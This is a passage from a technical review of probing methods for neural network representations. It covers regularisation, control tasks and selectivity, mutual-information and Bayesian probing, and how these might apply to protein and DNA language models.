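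When a flat boundary separates the training classes perfectly, a logistic probe needs a penalty on the size of its weights. Without one, the weights grow without limit, because scaling them up always reduces the training loss. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, found that labelled activations from text models are often close to separable in this way. They compared a fixed penalty with one chosen on validation data, using six models and six datasets. Choosing the penalty raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points on average across layers. It also made the learned direction more stable. When they repeatedly dropped a random 20% of the training examples, the median similarity between the resulting directions was 0.90 with the chosen penalty and 0.81 with the fixed one, where 1 means identical.

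A researcher can also limit the number of directions the probe receives. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, did this with an image network whose vectors, like ESM-2's, have 1,280 coordinates. They trained linear probes to sort 5,000 images into ten classes after replacing 40% of the training labels with wrong ones. With the default penalty, the probe was right on 49.0% of correctly labelled test images. Keeping only the roughly 60 directions in which the vectors varied most raised accuracy to 85.0%, close to the 88.8% that the full probe reached without label errors. Random directions gave three quarters of this improvement, so most of it came from having fewer directions.

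By Cover's formula, a linear probe that uses 1,280 directions can separate half of all binary labellings of 2,562 examples. With 60 directions, it can separate half of all labellings of only 122 examples. A low-rank head, by contrast, learns from the labels which directions to use.

Wang and Zhang did slightly better, reaching about 86%, by keeping all 1,280 directions and tuning the penalty on 1,000 correctly labelled images. Reducing the number of directions did not help when there were no wrong labels. The extra capacity was harmful mainly because it allowed the probe to fit wrong labels.

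Adding more examples of the same kind increases the squared singular values in proportion to the total number of examples, so a fixed λ restrains the probe less. If the middle column of the table came from 10 examples, 40 would raise the effective degrees of freedom from 2.40 to 2.81. But the degrees of freedom per example would fall from 0.24 to 0.07, leaving the probe much less room to fit individual labels. Gao and colleagues' theory predicts that accuracy depends on the number of examples per dimension, and accuracy on real activations followed the predicted trend as they varied the number of examples. They kept the dimension fixed in each test, so the result cannot show whether accuracy depends on the ratio or only on the number of examples.

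### Linear and nonlinear probes on 300 sentences

If a linear probe can already overfit a small dataset, a more flexible probe may do worse. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, tested this on audits of social bias. They probed six text models for gender, race, religion and age, with two groups for each. Some sentences contained a word that revealed the group, such as "man" or "woman". The others were neutral and had random labels. Each of the 72 settings used 300 sentences, of which 10%, 30% or 100% contained a revealing word.

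They counted a detection when the AUC on held-out sentences was significantly above 0.5. The usual formula underestimated how much AUC varies by chance under their cross-validation procedure, so they ran the procedure on pure noise and widened the margin by 40%. With the wider margin, the linear probe made 69 detections, an MLP made 53, and an SVM with a Gaussian kernel made 46. The median AUC was 0.015 lower for the MLP than for the linear probe in the same setting, and 0.068 lower for the SVM.

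Small differences like these can decide whether a probe makes a detection. With 300 sentences in two equal groups, a detection requires an AUC above about 0.58. When only 10% of the sentences contain a revealing word, the best expected AUC for any probe is about 0.595 under Hai and Li's theory. Most of the lost detections probably came from these settings.

The nonlinear probes did worse because of variance, the part of a probe's error that depends on which examples it was trained on. When 30% of the sentences contain a revealing word, the other 210 have random labels. The linear probe fitted even these almost perfectly, with a training AUC near 1, but its held-out AUC was only 0.67 to 0.73, against a theoretical maximum of about 0.755. An MLP or a Gaussian SVM can also bend its boundary around individual sentences. Where it bends depends on the random labels, which adds noise to the scores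 of new sentences and ranks more of them in the wrong order. Greater flexibility can make up for this if it captures a pattern that a linear probe misses, but in Hai and Li's model of the data a linear boundary is already the best possible.

More data reduces variance, but slowly if the penalty is weak. With the default penalty, Hai and Li's measurements imply that four times as many sentences would narrow the linear probe's gap between training and held-out AUC by only 8% to 15%. With a penalty 100 times stronger, the gap would narrow by 33% to 40%.

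The MLP beat the linear probe by more than 0.005 AUC in only four of the 72 settings, three of them on the BERT-base model, and its largest gain was 0.035. The MLP could have a larger advantage if the property depends on combinations of coordinates, or if the dataset has millions of labels. If an MLP probe scores below a linear one on 300 proteins, the representation may still contain nonlinear structure that the MLP had too few examples to learn.

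## What do control tasks reveal about stronger probes?

A stronger probe often scores slightly higher than a weaker one, but the scores alone do not show whether it extracted more from the representation or learned more from the labels. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to estimate how much a probe can learn from labels. They train the same kind of probe again on the same vectors, but with random labels unrelated to grammar.

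### Random labels for words

Their main task was to predict the part of speech of each word in English text, using 45 tags such as singular noun and past-tense verb. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word in the vocabulary and assigned it to every occurrence of that word. If "dog" drew the tag for a past-tense verb, it kept that tag in every sentence. They drew common tags more often than rare ones so that the labels had similar frequencies in both tasks.

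A control task draws a random tag C(v) for each word v and labels every token x_i with C(x_i), whatever the rest of the sentence contains. A probe can learn this task because most words in the test set also occur in training. The tags are drawn independently, so knowing the labels of "dog" and "cat" doesn't help predict the label of "horse", and the probe has to memorise each word's label separately. The model cannot have learned the labels during pretraining, because the researchers invented them afterwards. The best possible score is the share of test tokens whose word also occurs in the training set, plus lucky guesses on the rest.

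Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Memorising words can also inflate a probe's score on the real task. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, an essay that accompanies the paper, gives a toy example in which a model has only two internal symbols and so cannot separate two parts of speech, R and S. If the model's vectors also reveal which word is present, a probe can learn from the labels which words are R and which are S. The probe's accuracy then suggests that the model distinguishes R from S, when only the probe has learned to do so.

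### The part-of-speech results

Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a text model with two recurrent layers that read each sentence in both directions. They trained their probes on first-layer vectors from 39,832 sentences in the Penn Treebank, a corpus with hand-checked grammatical labels. By default, their MLP probes had 1,000 units in each hidden layer and no dropout. The table gives percentages, and rounding explains the small mismatches in the last column.

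| Probe | Setting | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | Default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | Default | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear | Dropout of 0.4 | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | Dropout of 0.4 | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | Dropout of 0.4 | 97.4 | 94.1 | 3.4 |
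| Linear | Rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

With default settings, the one-layer MLP beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real task and by 21.6 points on the control task. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the MLP's greater capacity may explain its small gain on the real task. The linear probe also memorised a great deal, probably partly because a few very common words make up much of any text, so memorising those alone gives a fairly high score.

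These numbers measure how much each probe can memorise, but they do not establish that the MLP relied on memorised words in the real task. Hewitt and Liang trained ten probes of each kind and compared their errors. The MLP was better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment", while the linear probe was better at recognising singular proper nouns. The MLP often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, apparently because it combined separate signals for the plural ending and the word's status as a name. They offer this only as a hypothesis, but it illustrates how a flexible probe could produce a distinction that the representation does not make.

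Their other task was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. The answer is a position in a sentence of varying length, so for the control task they assigned each word type one of three rules at random: point to itself, to the first word or to the last word. A bilinear probe reached 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control task. The one-layer MLP reached 92.3% and 93.0%, so its selectivity was −0.7. A negative value means only that this probe found the random rules easier than the grammar. Selectivity therefore depends on how hard the two tasks are, so values from different pairs of tasks are hard to compare.

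### Which limits on capacity worked

The most effective limit for part-of-speech tagging was a very small hidden layer. Reducing the one-layer MLP from 1,000 hidden units to 10 lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 12.2 points on the control task. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the usual MLP probes, with hundreds of hidden units, are much larger than the task requires.

Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also raised selectivity, especially on the dependency task. With a decay of 0.1, the selectivity of the one-layer MLP rose from −0.7 to 6.2, while its real accuracy fell from 92.3% to 90.5%. A bilinear probe with weaker decay reached 91.0%, so the one-layer MLP no longer had an advantage. A two-layer MLP with 50 hidden units still scored 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang take MLPs' higher accuracy on this task as a sign that some syntactic information in ELMo is not available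 to a bilinear probe. Finding a good penalty took some searching because no single value suited every probe.

Training on fewer sentences raised selectivity for part of speech, but it considerably reduced accuracy on the real dependency task. Hewitt and Liang expected less data to help because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a long list of arbitrary labels. A smaller training set also contains fewer distinct words, which lowers the best possible score on the control task for any probe. Some of the gain in selectivity must come from this lower maximum.

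Dropout, the most popular way to regularize probes at the time, did not reliably make MLPs more selective. With dropout of 0.4, the control accuracy of both MLPs rose slightly on the part-of-speech task. On the dependency task, dropout raised the bilinear probe's selectivity from 6.6 to 16.7, the highest value for that task in the main comparison. Early stopping had little effect on the part-of-speech task but made the MLPs more selective on the dependency task.

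Researchers usually regularise a model to narrow the gap between its training and test scores. Hewitt and Liang found that doing this to a probe isn't enough to make it selective. One likely reason is that memorising words also improves test accuracy, since most of them occur again in the test set. A penalty chosen to improve test accuracy may therefore still leave the probe able to memorise.

### A reversed ranking of two layers

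Like several earlier studies, Hewitt and Liang found that probes predicted part of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second, but selectivity was higher on the second layer. The linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the first layer and 96.6% on the second, with selectivities of 26.0 and 31.4. The MLP reached 97.3% and 97.0%, with selectivities of 4.5 and 8.8.

They suggest that the first layer scores higher because it is closer to the input, so a probe could more easily read the word's identity and use it as a clue to its part of speech. If so, the second layer might represent part of speech just as well, or better. The linear probe's control accuracy fits this explanation, since it was 71.2% on the first layer and 65.2% on the second.

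The dependency task gives the idea less support. With the bilinear probe, the first layer led by 5.2 points and had slightly higher selectivity (6.7 against 6.2). Only the MLP reversed the order. The accompanying *Designing and Interpreting Probes* is also cautious about the part-of-speech result, which it says "merely reopens the question" of which layer is better.

### What a protein version might look like

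No control task of this kind appears to have been published for a protein or DNA language model. Biological studies more often change the representation and keep the real labels. For example, *Diffusion Sequence Models for Enhanced Protein Representation and Generation* (2025) compared protein models against random vectors and an ESM-2 with random weights. The following design for secondary structure is therefore an untested illustration.

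The simplest choice is to treat amino acids as words. Each of the 20 receives a random label (helix, strand or neither) and keeps it in every protein, so a probe has only 20 pairings to memorise. ESM-2 learned to predict amino acids, so its vectors probably make them easy to identify. A linear probe and a large MLP would then both score close to 100% on the control task, and their scores would not show how their capacities differ. Both would also have negative selectivity. For instance, a probe with 80% accuracy on the real labels would have a selectivity of about −20 points.

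Longer fragments make the task harder. A researcher could give a random label to each of the 8,000 (20³) possible sequences of three amino acids and assign that label to the middle residue. The next table shows how often each fragment would occur on average in the dataset of Joeres and colleagues, which has about 2.8 million residues.

| Fragment length | Possible fragments | Average occurrences of each |
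|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 140,000 |
| 2 | 400 | 7,000 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 350 |
| 4 | 160,000 | 17.5 |
| 5 | 3,200,000 | 0.9 |

Nearly every three-letter fragment in the test set would also occur in training, so a probe that memorises well could score close to 100%. Many five-letter test fragments would be new, and any probe would have to guess their labels. Three letters also suit the size of the probes. By Cover's formula, a linear probe on ESM-2 vectors can fit half of all two-class labellings of 2,562 points, so it is very unlikely to memorise 8,000 fragments perfectly. The task would be even harder in practice because the same fragment produces a different vector in each protein. An MLP with hundreds of hidden units could memorise more.

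A control task for DNA could use a model's own tokens in place of words. *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* (2026) describes the 500-million-parameter Nucleotide Transformer v2, which mostly reads DNA in blocks of six letters. Its vocabulary of 4,107 tokens includes all 4,096 possible blocks, and each block could receive one random label.

Control tasks for whole-protein labels need a different design, because a protein in the test set should not also occur in training. If every protein had its own random label, the test labels would be unpredictable. A researcher could instead give each protein family one random label and put members of every family in both the training and test sets. High control accuracy would then show that the probe can recognise families and memorise a label for each, an ability that a permutation test would not detect.

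Even a well-designed control task of this kind measures only memorisation. An MLP that learned general rules about helices from the real labels could not use them on random fragment labels. A probe could therefore have high selectivity even if the probe itself had learned much of the biology.

### Control accuracy also depends on the representation

To do well on a control task, the probe has to identify each word from its vector and learn which label goes with that word. If a layer makes words hard to identify, control accuracy falls and selectivity may rise, even though the probe has not changed.

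Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found strong evidence of this in GPT-2 Small, a left-to-right text model with 12 layers. They compared two ordinary probes with a method that adds no classifier. Their method places 200 trainable vectors in front of the input and adds a new token for each label. The model's weights stay fixed, and its prediction is the label token with the highest probability.

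Each method was tested on the real model and on a copy with random weights. The table shows accuracy in per cent for part-of-speech tagging and for a control task that assigns one random tag to each word.

| Method | Pretrained, real task | Pretrained, control | Random weights, real task | Random weights, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| MLP | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
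| Logistic regression | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

On the random copy, prompting did barely better than always guessing the most common tag, which gives 12.58% accuracy. The MLP reached 47.89%, so it could learn much more of the task without help from pretraining. By this comparison, prompting is the least likely of the three methods to lead researchers to credit pretraining with what the probe learned. Selectivity on the pretrained model ranks the methods in the opposite order, with prompting at 19.80, the MLP at 24.43 and logistic regression at 40.81.

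Li and colleagues trace the contradiction to the assumption that only the probe determines control accuracy. Replacing the pretrained weights with random ones lowered control accuracy by 13 points for logistic regression, 24 for the MLP and 67 for prompting, so the model's weights matter too. The fall for prompting is harder to interpret because prompting works through the model's own layers, and random weights therefore disable part of the probe. The results for logistic regression and the MLP don't have this problem.

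Hewitt and Liang also probed an untrained recurrent network, where the linear probe's control accuracy was 75.7%, above the 71.2% for ELMo's first layer. Random weights therefore made memorising easier in this network, although they made it harder in GPT-2. The results probably differ because Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors as input to the random network, whereas Li and colleagues reset all the weights.

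A more general version of the objection follows if representations are lossless, as the first section and *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* both assume. If a vector determines its word, it also determines the control label, so a strong enough probe with enough data would approach the ceiling on the control task. The same paper rejects the contrast between reading a representation and learning the task, which the next section discusses.

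The objection is most damaging when researchers use selectivity to measure what a representation contains. Barez and colleagues, for instance, write that high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes" the property, but high selectivity could also mean that word identity is hard to read from the representation. Hewitt and Liang more modestly call selectivity a diagnostic tool that puts a probe's accuracy in context, and they recommend it alongside comparisons with random representations.

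On this reading, selectivity is most useful for comparing probes on the same vectors. When a linear probe and an MLP both read ELMo's first layer, they have the same word information available, so the 21.6-point difference in control accuracy does reflect the probes. Comparing layers or models is riskier because that information can differ. The same would be true of protein models, whose last layers Joeres and colleagues think specialise in predicting amino acids. If amino acids are easier to identify in those layers, a control task based on amino acids would become easier with depth, and selectivity would fall for a reason unrelated to secondary structure.

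### Shuffled labels

*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) follows the original design closely, giving each distinct word a random part of speech. Other recent studies shuffle the labels among individual examples, which removes the structure that made the control task learnable. The label of a held-out example is then unpredictable, so a probe of any size will score near chance on average. Subtracting that score from the probe's score on the real task cannot show which of two probes is better at memorising.

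Shuffling does test whether a real score could be due to chance, as in the permutation test of the previous section. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) applied this check to a model of electrical recordings from the brain. A probe that separated people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people scored 0.860, against an average of 0.507 over 100 shuffles. The scores for separating Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia were 0.670 and 0.517, but the shuffled scores varied so much that this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.099).

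The two kinds of control are easy to confuse. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, randomly assigned each question one of four answers and reported selectivity. It treats control accuracy above chance as a sign of the probe's capacity. But unless the same question occurs in both the training and test data, a probe cannot predict the random answer to a test question better than chance. Even a probe with unlimited capacity should score about 25% on the control, so selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus about 25 points.

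A better control uses whatever regularity a probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probed vectors from a text model's written-out reasoning to predict whether inserting them into another run (patching) would succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gives all vectors at the same position a single random label, so a probe can solve it only by recovering the position. Another shuffles the real labels within each position, which keeps each position's success rate but removes any link between labels and individual vectors. A probe that beats this control must be separating successes from failures at the same position.

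### Widening a probe on real and shuffled labels

A single comparison covers only one probe size. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) repeated their comparison across a range of probe sizes. They studied π0.5, a model that controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. Their probes predicted task progress, which they define as the fraction of the robot's trajectory remaining, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end.

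Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a linear probe and MLPs with one hidden layer of 32 to 1,024 units. Each probe learned the real progress labels in one run and labels shuffled across all examples in another. If extra units improve the fit to real labels much more than the fit to shuffled ones, the improvement is unlikely to be memorisation alone. They report a large gap between the two fits even for the widest probes, and conclude that the layer contains information about progress.

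How much the gap shows about capacity depends on whether it is measured on training or validation data. On the training data, a probe with enough capacity could close the gap by memorising the shuffled labels, so a large gap would show that even 1,024 units were too few to memorise them under this training procedure. On validation data, memorising shuffled labels does not help. Progress is spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, so the best strategy with shuffled labels is always to predict 0.5, for an average error of about 0.25. The gap would then stay large at every width, even if the MLP had learned to estimate progress itself. Bhardwaj and colleagues recorded both errors, but their stated conclusion does not distinguish between them.

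In another test, they changed the object named in the instruction so that the robot was no longer carrying out the stated task. A linear probe on the same layer, which had explained 95% of the variance in progress, made almost the same predictions as before. The probe had probably learned to estimate progress from the images alone, a weakness that shuffled labels could not reveal.

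## Should researchers use the strongest probe they can train?

Hewitt and Liang wanted to limit the capacity of probes because a strong one might learn the task itself. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues reply that there is "no difference between learning the task and probing for linguistic structure". Because they treat a probe's score as an estimate of mutual information, they advise researchers to use whichever probe predicts best, however complex it is.

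### A better probe gives a tighter bound

Let T be the property, such as the label helix, strand or neither, and let R be the representation. The entropy H(T) measures the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at R. With three equally common labels it is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The conditional entropy H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal reader, who knows R and all the true probabilities and has unlimited computing power. Mutual information is the difference:

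I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, because nobody knows the true probabilities p. A probe supplies its own estimates q. Its cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ q(t | r) over labelled examples, is the loss that most classification probes already minimise. It splits into two parts:

H_q(T | R) = H(T | R) + KL(p‖q).

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, so

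I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R).

Suppose that H(T) is 1.5 bits, and that a linear probe has a cross-entropy of 0.9 bits and an MLP probe has one of 0.8. The linear probe shows that R holds at least 0.6 bits of information about the label, and the MLP shows that it holds at least 0.7, which is closer to the true value. Apart from sampling error in the test set, no probe can overestimate the information in R, because its cross-entropy cannot fall below H(T | R). On this view, it is not a problem if a probe learns the task, because it can predict new labels from a vector only if the vector carries information about them.

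The bound applies to new data, so the strongest probe is the one with the lowest cross-entropy on held-out examples, not necessarily the one with the most parameters. With 300 labelled proteins, a linear probe may well be the strongest.

### The data-processing argument

A frozen model computes R from the input sequence S and nothing else. Anyone who has S could therefore compute R, so an ideal reader of S can predict T at least as well as an ideal reader of R. This is the data-processing inequality:

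I(T;R) ≤ I(T;S).

If R is lossless, an ideal reader can work back from it to S, as in the first section's argument, so I(T;S) ≤ I(T;R) as well. Both inequalities hold only if

I(T;R) = I(T;S).

An embedding that preserves a protein's sequence therefore holds exactly as much information about its structure as the sequence itself does, with or without pretraining. If the smallest ESM-2 and the 650-million-parameter version both preserve the sequence, they hold equal information about secondary structure, although Joeres and colleagues' linear probes scored much higher on the larger one.

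Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues accept this consequence. They write that, under their own definition, looking for syntax in a sentence's embeddings is "nonsensical" because the answer is known in advance. A perfect probe would reveal facts about the language but none about the representation. There are such facts about proteins too. In *Protein Secondary Structure*, Crooks and Brenner measured the mutual information between amino acid sequences and secondary structure without probing a neural network, and found that local correlations between the two supply only a quarter of the information needed to determine the structure. A perfect probe would give the same figure from any lossless representation of the same local stretch of sequence.

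The equality depends on no two inputs sharing a representation. The 2020 paper argues that a coincidence is extremely unlikely because there are countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors. This makes the assumption plausible but does not prove it, since a network's vectors are not random. The later proof by Nikolaou and colleagues does not cover BERT, the text model that the 2020 paper discusses, because BERT, like ESM-2, reads in both directions.

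Pooling could break the equality by giving two sequences the same average. In *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?*, Kreuer, Ouaari and Pfeifer found no such pairs among 2,000 sequences of 100 nucleotides, though they note that such a sample cannot prove uniqueness. They also trained decoders to rebuild the DNA from its mean-pooled vector, scoring the results by edit similarity, where 1 means identical. Similarity fell from 0.98 at 10 nucleotides to 0.68 at 100 for Nucleotide Transformer v2, and from almost 1.00 at 15 nucleotides to 0.67 at 100 for Evo 2, another DNA model. Even if the longer sequences all have distinct vectors, these decoders could not recover them exactly.

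### Control functions and information gain

Since I(T;R) cannot separate one lossless representation from another, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues measure how much of it goes beyond a simple baseline. They define a control function c, which throws away part of R. In their experiments, c reduces the vector of a word in context to the word alone and then looks up a fixed vector for that word. The information gain is

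G = I(T;R) − I(T;c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R).

For secondary structure, c could keep only the amino acid at each position. The gain would then be the information that the rest of the protein adds about the label.

By the data-processing inequality, the true gain is never negative. Researchers estimate it by training one probe on c(R) and another on R, then subtracting the second cross-entropy from the first. Each cross-entropy exceeds the true conditional entropy by its own divergence term, so the estimate differs from the true gain by the difference between the two terms. The estimated gain is therefore not a lower bound on the true gain, even though each probe alone gives a lower bound on mutual information. If the probe on R is further from ideal than the probe on c(R), the estimate is too low and can be negative.

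They tested this on multilingual BERT in eleven languages: Basque, Czech, English, Finnish, Indonesian, Korean, Marathi, Tamil, Telugu, Turkish and Urdu. The tasks were part-of-speech labelling and dependency labelling, which names the grammatical relation between two linked words, such as subject or object. For each estimate they trained 50 MLPs with randomly chosen depth, width and dropout, and kept the one with the lowest validation cross-entropy. One control used fastText, a set of pretrained word vectors that don't depend on the surrounding sentence, and another used one-hot encodings of words. The table gives some of their results in bits.

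| Task | Language | H(T) | BERT | fastText | One-hot | Gain over fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Part of speech | Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.15 | 0.27 |
| Part of speech | Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.88 | −0.13 |
| Dependency label | English | 4.48 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.35 | 0.55 |
| Dependency label | Korean | 4.17 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 1.50 | 0.36 |
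| Dependency label | Turkish | 3.95 | 1.12 | 1.17 | 2.01 | 0.05 |

On part of speech, BERT had a positive gain over fastText in only five of the eleven languages, and never more than 9% of H(T). On dependency labels, the gain was positive in every language but peaked at 12%, in English. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues conclude that most words are not very ambiguous in their part of speech, which makes part-of-speech tagging a poor task for studying context.

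They attribute the negative gains to limited training data, which left the probe on BERT further from ideal than the probe on fastText. The two controls, fastText and one-hot vectors, suggest that this problem is large. Both depend only on the word, so if every word has its own vector, both hold the same information about the label. Yet in English their cross-entropies on part of speech differ by 0.25 bits, more than BERT's gain over fastText. A one-hot probe can only guess for a word missing from the training data, while fastText gives similar vectors to related words. The experiment therefore measured how easily a probe could learn from each representation at least as much as it measured information. They end the paper by asking researchers to define "ease of extraction" properly.

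### How far do the two kinds of control agree?

The same paper criticises control tasks. Because these tasks give each word a single label, they remove the ambiguity of words such as "love", which can be a noun or a verb. Choosing probes for high selectivity favours those that memorise badly, but Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues see no reason to penalise memorisation, since learning words is part of learning a language.

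Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend Hewitt and Liang's original distinction. Combining the formulas above gives

H_q(T | R) = H(T) − I(T;R) + KL(p‖q).

A low cross-entropy can come from a representation that holds a lot of information or from a probe whose probabilities are close to the true ones. Zhu and Rudzicz equate the second case with a probe that has learned the task. The equation is consistent with the 2020 argument, because the cross-entropy cannot fall below H(T | R) however small the divergence is. It also explains why a difference between two scores is ambiguous, since the representation with the lower cross-entropy may hold more information or may have a probe that is closer to ideal.

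They also argue that selectivity and information gain are nearly equivalent. If selectivity is measured with cross-entropy instead of accuracy, the error of each criterion is a difference between two divergence terms plus a constant. They dismiss the remaining difference as irrelevant by assuming that the control labels are independent of the representation. In Hewitt and Liang's design, the labels depend on the word, which can be identified from the representation, so the equivalence does not extend to the original control task.

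To compare the criteria empirically, they trained MLP probes on multilingual BERT to predict part of speech in English, French and Spanish, using over 10,000 combinations of settings. They ranked the settings by each criterion and computed the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation between selectivity and gain was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish.

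Zhu and Rudzicz write that the criteria "highly agree" because these correlations are about as high as those between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same control, which ranged from 0.06 to 0.18, but all of these correlations are weak. A researcher would often pick a different probe by gain than by selectivity, and switching from accuracy to cross-entropy would change the ranking about as much.

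The two criteria led to some of the same general advice, such as using a small penalty on large weights. Stopping before 24,000 training steps could make probes worse by either criterion. Small probes usually did well, but those with one hidden layer of 40 to 80 units beat linear ones.

The comparison also uses gain differently from the 2020 paper. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues chose the probe on R and the probe on c(R) separately, each for its lowest cross-entropy. Zhu and Rudzicz scored a single group of settings by the difference between the two cross-entropies, so a setting could rank highly because it did badly on the control.

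### Raw text passes the test

If "encodes T" means "has high mutual information with T", then a file of raw protein sequences encodes secondary structure as well as any model could. *Conditional probing*, by Hewitt, Liang and others, gives two examples that show how broad this definition is. A representation that assigns each sentence its own arbitrary whole number has the same mutual information with every property as BERT's vectors do. An encrypted document is as informative about its topic as the readable version, because mutual information does not depend on how much computation it takes to extract the information, even if that includes breaking the cipher.

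Both sides accept the mathematics, but Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues took it to cast doubt on probing, while *Conditional probing* concludes that "estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing". A model like BERT contributes computation that makes a property easier to read. The same paper adds that information gain, despite its theory, amounts in practice to an older method, which trains one probe on the representation and one on a baseline, then subtracts the baseline result.

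In *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023) keep mutual information as the target and treat a weak probe as a poor estimator of it. They use this to explain why linear probes often score best in the middle of a network, which seems to violate the data-processing inequality. They argue that the true mutual information falls or stays level with depth, but the linear estimate gets closer to it in the middle layers because those layers arrange the classes so that a linear boundary can separate them.

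They tested this on XLS-R, a speech model with 24 layers, using 76 words and 99 phonemes (speech sounds) as labels. To get a stronger probe for a given layer, they fine-tuned all the later layers along with the classifier. This always gave a higher estimate than the linear probe, which suggests that later layers still held information about the words in a form that a linear probe could not fully extract. But the stronger probe also started from the model's pretrained weights, so its advantage does not come from capacity alone.

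Choi and colleagues also propose a measure of how "good" a representation is. They prove that a linear probe's estimate can come within e^(−d) of the true mutual information when a flat boundary separates two equally common classes with margin d. Their proof doesn't limit the probe's weights, and multiplying them all by ten also multiplies d by ten. The bound can therefore distinguish between representations only if something, such as a penalty, keeps the weights small.

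### The Bayesian revision

Pimentel and Cotterell, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, revised its framework in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021). They write that the earlier analysis covered only the case of unlimited data, where "there is no point in using pre-trained functions". Their new measure depends on how many labelled examples the reader has seen.

The reader is now a Bayesian agent, which has a family of possible rules and a prior that assigns a probability to each. After seeing a dataset d_N of N labelled examples, it updates these probabilities and predicts new labels. Bayesian mutual information is the number of bits by which access to R improves those predictions:

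I_θ(R → T | d_N) = H_θ(T | d_N) − H_θ(T | R, d_N).

Both terms on the right are cross-entropies between the actual labels and the agent's beliefs, so mistaken beliefs increase them. Suppose X and Y are independent and each takes one of three values with equal probability. Before seeing any data, an agent believes that X matches Y with probability 1/2 and takes each of the other two values with probability 1/4. Without Y, it would give each value of X a probability of 1/3, for a cross-entropy of 1.585 bits. With Y, its cross-entropy rises to 1.667 bits. The Bayesian mutual information is therefore −0.082 bits, while the ordinary mutual information is zero.

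The data-processing inequality does not hold for this measure. A model can turn a sequence into vectors that give an agent with limited data more information than the sequence itself does, which is consistent with the common experience that pretrained vectors help. As N grows, the measure approaches I(T;R) if the agent's family includes the true rule, so all lossless representations are again equal. Otherwise, the measure approaches the most information that the family can extract.

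Pimentel and Cotterell applied this to English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish. They trained MLPs with up to two hidden layers on 50 dataset sizes, from one example to the whole corpus. In English, random word vectors slowly approached fastText on part of speech as the data grew, which the theory predicts for two controls that both identify the word. With plenty of English data, the text model ALBERT gave the most information. With very few examples, fastText already gave positive information about dependency labels, but BERT and similar models gave negative information because the probes overfitted their high-dimensional vectors. The number of labelled examples can therefore affect which representation is more informative.

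*Probing Graph Representations* (2023), a study of networks that process graphs, describes the same conceptual problem with ordinary mutual information and discusses the Bayesian version as an alternative. Researchers who use the Bayesian version must still choose a probe, since the agent's family and prior affect every value short of the limit. In Pimentel and Cotterell's experiments, the agent was in practice an ordinary MLP probe with a penalty on large weights.

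### What the two camps still dispute

Neither camp has a reason to weaken the probe when the question is whether information is present at all. Privacy is the clearest case. Kreuer, Ouaari and Pfeifer wanted to know whether someone who intercepts DNA embeddings could identify the donor, and a weak decoder would have understated the risk. With Evo 2 embeddings, they picked the right person from a panel of candidates 99% of the time using 32 positions where people commonly differ, assuming the attacker knows where in the genome those positions lie. A strong probe is also informative when a representation is known to lose information but we don't know how much remains, as with the vector at one position of a left-to-right protein model.

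The camps still disagree about cases like the example in the first section, where a probe learns from the labels which neighbouring amino acids tend to form a helix. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues would say that the probe has extracted this information from the vectors, while Hewitt and Liang would say that the link between the neighbours and the helix may exist only in the probe. Both interpretations fit the same scores, so training a more accurate probe would not settle the disagreement.

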